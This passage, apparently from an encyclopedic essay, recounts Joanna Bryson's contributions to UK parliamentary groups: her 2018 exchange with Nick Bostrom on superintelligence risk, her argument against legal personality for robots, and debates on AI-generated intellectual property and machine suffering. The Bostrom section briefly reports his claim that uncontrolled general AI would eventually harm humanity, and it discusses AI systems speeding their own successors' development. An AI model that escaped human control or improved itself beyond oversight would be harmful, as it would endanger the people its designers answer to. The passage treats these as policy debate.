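The group clearly used her evidence. The first theme of its report is that AI makes existing social problems resurface, and the passage on bias credits her by name before stating that AI is an artefact and that humans should be held responsible for it. This shows the use of her testimony more clearly than anything in the first half of the Lords committee's report. That use carried less weight, though, because the group was only summarising its speakers.

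### Bostrom and the long-term risks, July 2018

On 19 July 2018, Bryson spoke alongside Nick Bostrom at a meeting of the all-party group for Future Generations in the House of Commons. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired it. Three months earlier, the Lords committee had called the real risks of AI far more mundane than superintelligence. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had worked with the students who founded the all-party group. The group's own record, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, dates the meeting to 2017, but Bryson's blog and curriculum vitae both give 2018.

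Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, spoke first. He expected AI systems to stay "narrow", each good at one kind of task, and progress to remain roughly linear. Bryson disagreed that AI would stay narrow. She thought no intelligence was more general than Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and that AI was already ahead of natural intelligence in every regard. But she agreed that a singularity, a runaway leap in machine intelligence, was very unlikely.

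Her reason was the time and energy that search takes. To act intelligently, an agent has to find the right thing to do at the right time, and the number of possible plans is the number of options raised to the power of the number of steps. With 100 possible actions, there are 100², or 10,000, two-step plans and 100¹⁰ ten-step plans, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Running many processors at once saves time but not energy. Bryson concluded that omniscience was not a real threat and that no single algorithm would solve all of AI.

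Bostrom spoke after her and, by her account, answered that DeepMind's success at Go showed how AI could overcome these numbers. Bryson replied on her blog that progress at Go had been steady and predictable, and she doubted that the technique would work in search spaces not designed to be fun for humans. That doubt looks weaker now, because in 2022 DeepMind adapted the technique to search for ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and found some faster than any then known. Her argument about the number of possible plans is also weaker than it seems, because people face the same number and manage with shortcuts. A machine with better shortcuts could outplan them without searching every possibility.

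APPG for Future Generations records that Bostrom saw a very real chance that a general AI superior to people would emerge within a few decades. He thought policymakers should take the risk seriously even if they considered it unlikely. If nobody learned to control such systems, he thought it virtually certain that they would eventually harm humanity. He also feared an arms race between countries or companies, and raised the possibility that people would mistreat digital minds.

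Bostrom's remark that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years particularly annoyed Bryson. She considered AI safety part of software safety, which engineers had worked on for decades and which was the subject of her doctorate. They seem to have meant different things by the term. Safety engineers usually check whether a system meets its specification, whereas Bostrom was worried about a very capable system whose designers had specified the wrong goal.

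Bryson put inequality and security first. She said AI gives individuals new powers but also makes workers more interchangeable, which she expected to increase inequality. She had given the Lords no target for the Gini coefficient, but she now suggested about 0.27, citing an International Monetary Fund blog post. She argued that innovators cannot get the resources they need below that level, and that inequality undermines security and the economy above it. She preferred a higher minimum wage to a universal basic income, because employment makes people depend on one another and binds communities together.

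Bryson illustrated how AI changes work with an example from a visit to the Royal Bank of Scotland. Customers there telephoned staff more often after the bank introduced chatbots, but the bots dealt with all the easy questions, and some of the existing support staff could not help with the hard ones. She wanted such workers to have unemployment insurance and access to education. She also worried about companies predicting how individuals would behave. She disagreed with the researcher Kate Crawford on this subject, insisting that prediction from photographs and social media clicks really worked and was improving.

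Bryson ended by telling the group that AI was already producing existential threats, and gave the break-up of the EU and of NATO as examples. An existential risk in Bostrom's sense is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either break-up could make a catastrophic war more likely, but would not itself be a catastrophe on that scale. She may have had threats like these in mind when she joined the Cambridge Union team arguing that AI is an existential threat in October 2023, so her part in the debate is weak evidence that she had come round to Bostrom's view.

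Bryson told the group that several gradual changes can interact to produce what is effectively a singularity. AI systems that help develop their successors could be an example, because each improvement might speed up the next. Felten's forecast of linear progress left out this possibility. Bryson's point that computation takes time and energy implies that such a process would have limits, but not that those limits are low.

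### The case against legal personality, December 2021

On 13 December 2021 the two all-party groups held a joint session on the rights of robots, again chaired by Lord Clement-Jones. Bryson spoke alongside David Gunkel, a philosopher who has written in defence of robot rights, and Jacob Turner, a barrister. Bryson (2021) published the notes for her talk as *Why AI is amoral, and artefacts can't consent*. She normally declined such events because she found the phrase "robot rights" abhorrent, but she felt obliged to accept an invitation from her country's parliament.

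The notes go quickly from the design of artefacts to the danger of shell companies, which exist to keep their owners out of reach of the law. The reasoning about punishment in between comes from Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, a short paper whose answer is that we cannot. Together they give an argument in four steps:

1. People design artefacts. A robot's basic design results from conscious decisions, even if its developers used machine learning, and society ordinarily holds people responsible for decisions of that kind.
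2. Law keeps order mainly by dissuasion. Compensation matters less than making wrongdoing costly. Bryson's example is the American woman who won a very large award after McDonald's coffee burned her. She did not need that much money, but a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler.
3. Courts cannot dissuade a machine in this way. Prison and fines work because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. An engineer could fit a robot with a bomb that goes off after five minutes alone, and solitude would then be far more destructive to the robot than to a person, but no other part of the robot would care.
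4. Legal personality would therefore shield the people behind the machine. A company could automate part of its business, register the system as a legal person and cap its own legal and tax liabilities at the cost of setting it up. Bryson called the result a perfect shell company.

Bryson recommended that the law not let anyone limit their liability by automating a process or obscuring who is accountable for a product. Whoever chooses to let a system run autonomously should, in her view, pay the fine or go to jail if it breaks the law. Her argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. She presented it as advice on what the law should do, a question she thought science could not settle.

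The third step is the most open to challenge. Bryson wrote that a human's aversion to losing status and years of life "cannot easily be programmed", a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. She also assumed that engineers build systems from separate modules, as they do a telephone. A large neural network instead learns its behaviour as a whole, and training with penalties can teach it to avoid an outcome. Even so, fining such a network would achieve nothing unless its developer then retrained it. Only the developer can respond to the fine, so Bryson's conclusion still holds.

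Bryson also wrote in her notes that most moral philosophers now agree that an enslaved person could not consent to sex with their owner, because the owner held too much power. She thought artefacts posed a similar problem, and asked whether a just society could treat something people have designed as able to give or withhold consent. A companion robot that says yes, for example, does so because its manufacturer designed it to. The comparison is uncomfortable because slaves were people whom the law wrongly treated as property, and defenders of robot rights fear that the law will make the same mistake again. Bryson would answer that robots, unlike slaves, are designed by people.

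### The 2017 paper and its critics

The fuller legal case is in "Of, for, and by the people", which Bryson published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in September 2017 with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge. She said they influenced it far more than she did. The legal scholar John Danaher analysed the paper a month later in *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?*

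On his reading, Bryson and her co-authors accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. Legal personality is a set of rights and duties that the law can grant in whole or in part, and companies and rivers have received it. But they argue that granting it to robots would not serve the purposes of the legal system, which in their view should put human interests first when these conflict with those of other beings. They think robots are unlikely to deserve moral protection soon, and that owners could use robots with legal personality to avoid liability. In one respect this would be worse than with a company, because a court can sometimes look behind a company to the people who direct it, but an advanced robot might have nobody giving it instructions.

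Danaher agreed with much of this but thought the comparison incomplete. Companies could use autonomous machines to escape blame under existing law too, by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A parliament that legislated for robot personality would at least have to decide who pays, so doing nothing might be worse. This is a good objection to leaving the law alone, but Bryson wanted a rule that makes the person who deploys a system answer for it, which would remove that defence without creating a new legal person. Danaher also suspected that other legislation would work better than personality.

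Opponents of legal personality for robots already had official support. The European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider it, and the Commission had rejected the idea. In November 2021, a few weeks before the joint session, 193 countries agreed a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI that opposes legal personality for AI systems. The recommendation is not binding, and Bryson noted that not everyone at the session seemed to know about it.

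### Companies and intellectual property

Turner compared AI to companies, which can be legal persons, in *Animals have legal rights, so why not AI?*, an article for the *Independent* that week. He pointed out that people can also use companies to evade responsibility, but nobody proposes abolishing them. Instead, courts hold the humans responsible in exceptional cases. He argued that an AI with legal personality would give victims somebody to sue, that it would need only a few of the rights a legal person can have, and that it should still have human owners and directors.

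Bryson replied that legal personality works for companies only to the extent that the people in control suffer when the company does wrong. With shell companies they do not, and she thought these abuses were becoming more common. Turner's safeguard that every AI person must have a human owner also weakens his case, because the victim can already sue the owner, and the new legal person adds little except a possible limit on what the owner has to pay.

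Turner's second reason was that the law may not specify who owns a painting or a vaccine that an AI produces. The all-party group on AI took up this question on 24 January 2022. Bryson's fellow speakers included David Holdsworth of the Intellectual Property Office, Ryan Abbott of the University of Surrey, and representatives of the drug company GSK and the telecoms company BT. Bryson left only a brief account of the session, describing an apparent consensus that AI did not need legal personality because the firm that owned it was already a legal person.

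This answers who would hold the rights, but not whether the law should protect a work with no human author. The UK government found that respondents to its consultation agreed that AI itself should not own intellectual property, but disagreed about whether its creations should be protected.

### Machines that might suffer

Bostrom told the 2018 meeting that many people already accept that laboratory mice can suffer, and he asked why digital minds should not receive the same concern. He warned that without criteria for deciding when a machine's interests begin to count, people might commit atrocities without knowing it.

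Bryson replied that suffering in a machine would result from a decision to build it that way, and asked what right anyone had to make a product that could suffer. She and her co-authors accepted for the sake of argument that a unique, suffering AI might benefit from legal personality, but thought the harm from companies offloading their responsibilities onto it would far outweigh this benefit. She also wanted manufacturers to make commercial AI replaceable, with backups, so that nobody would suffer from losing it.

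That is a strong argument against building such a machine, but it is little help if someone has already built one, perhaps by accident. Developers do not choose everything a trained system learns, so they might not know what they had made. At the joint session Bryson considered the related case of a machine that people cannot help identifying with, and suggested either banning it or protecting it as we protect works of art. We protect art for the sake of the people who value it, whereas a being that could suffer would need protection for its own sake, possibly against its owner.

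Some protections would not require legal personality. Turner noted that animals have a right not to be treated cruelly but cannot own property. A year after the session, in Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel similarly said that the rights of robots might be very different from those of humans. Bryson had prepared notes on rights for the joint session, including a passage on the misery of factory-farmed pigs, but decided not to use them. Her case against legal personality is therefore much more developed than her case against every kind of right.

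Technology companies disagree about this in public. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, though it remained deeply uncertain whether they had any moral status. The same year Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued that there was no evidence of consciousness in AI systems, and worried that systems that merely seemed conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights. Bryson's argument differs from his because it would apply even to a conscious machine. It also does not rule out research into model welfare, because such research gives a model no legal status and leaves the company liable for its product.

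### A robot before a select committee

In October 2018 the Commons Education Committee invited Pepper, a humanoid robot from Middlesex University, to answer questions during an inquiry into the fourth industrial revolution. Bryson's website lists an article about the invitation, *The UK Parliament Asking a Robot to Testify About AI Is a Dumb Idea*, in her press coverage for that year.

Her argument about law explains the objection. People had programmed Pepper's answers in advance, so the evidence was theirs. MPs can press a human witness to explain an answer, and the Commons can treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt, but neither power could influence Pepper's answers. If an answer had been false, the committee would have had to ask the university who wrote it, and it could have called that person as the witness instead.

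The invitation did little practical harm, because it gave Pepper no legal rights and MPs knew they were watching a demonstration. But presenting a product as a witness encourages the public to think it has views of its own. That works against the EPSRC principle, which Bryson helped to write, that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

### Later contact with Parliament

Bryson lists no evidence to a select committee after her five pages for the Lords in 2017. Her list stops in June 2025, and she may have forgotten a submission or made one since. But the list is detailed and includes private consultations and round tables, such as meetings on ethical AI with Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Holmes in February and March 2023. She also notes that a parliamentary research briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in the UK*, cites the 2017 *Science* paper on learned bias.
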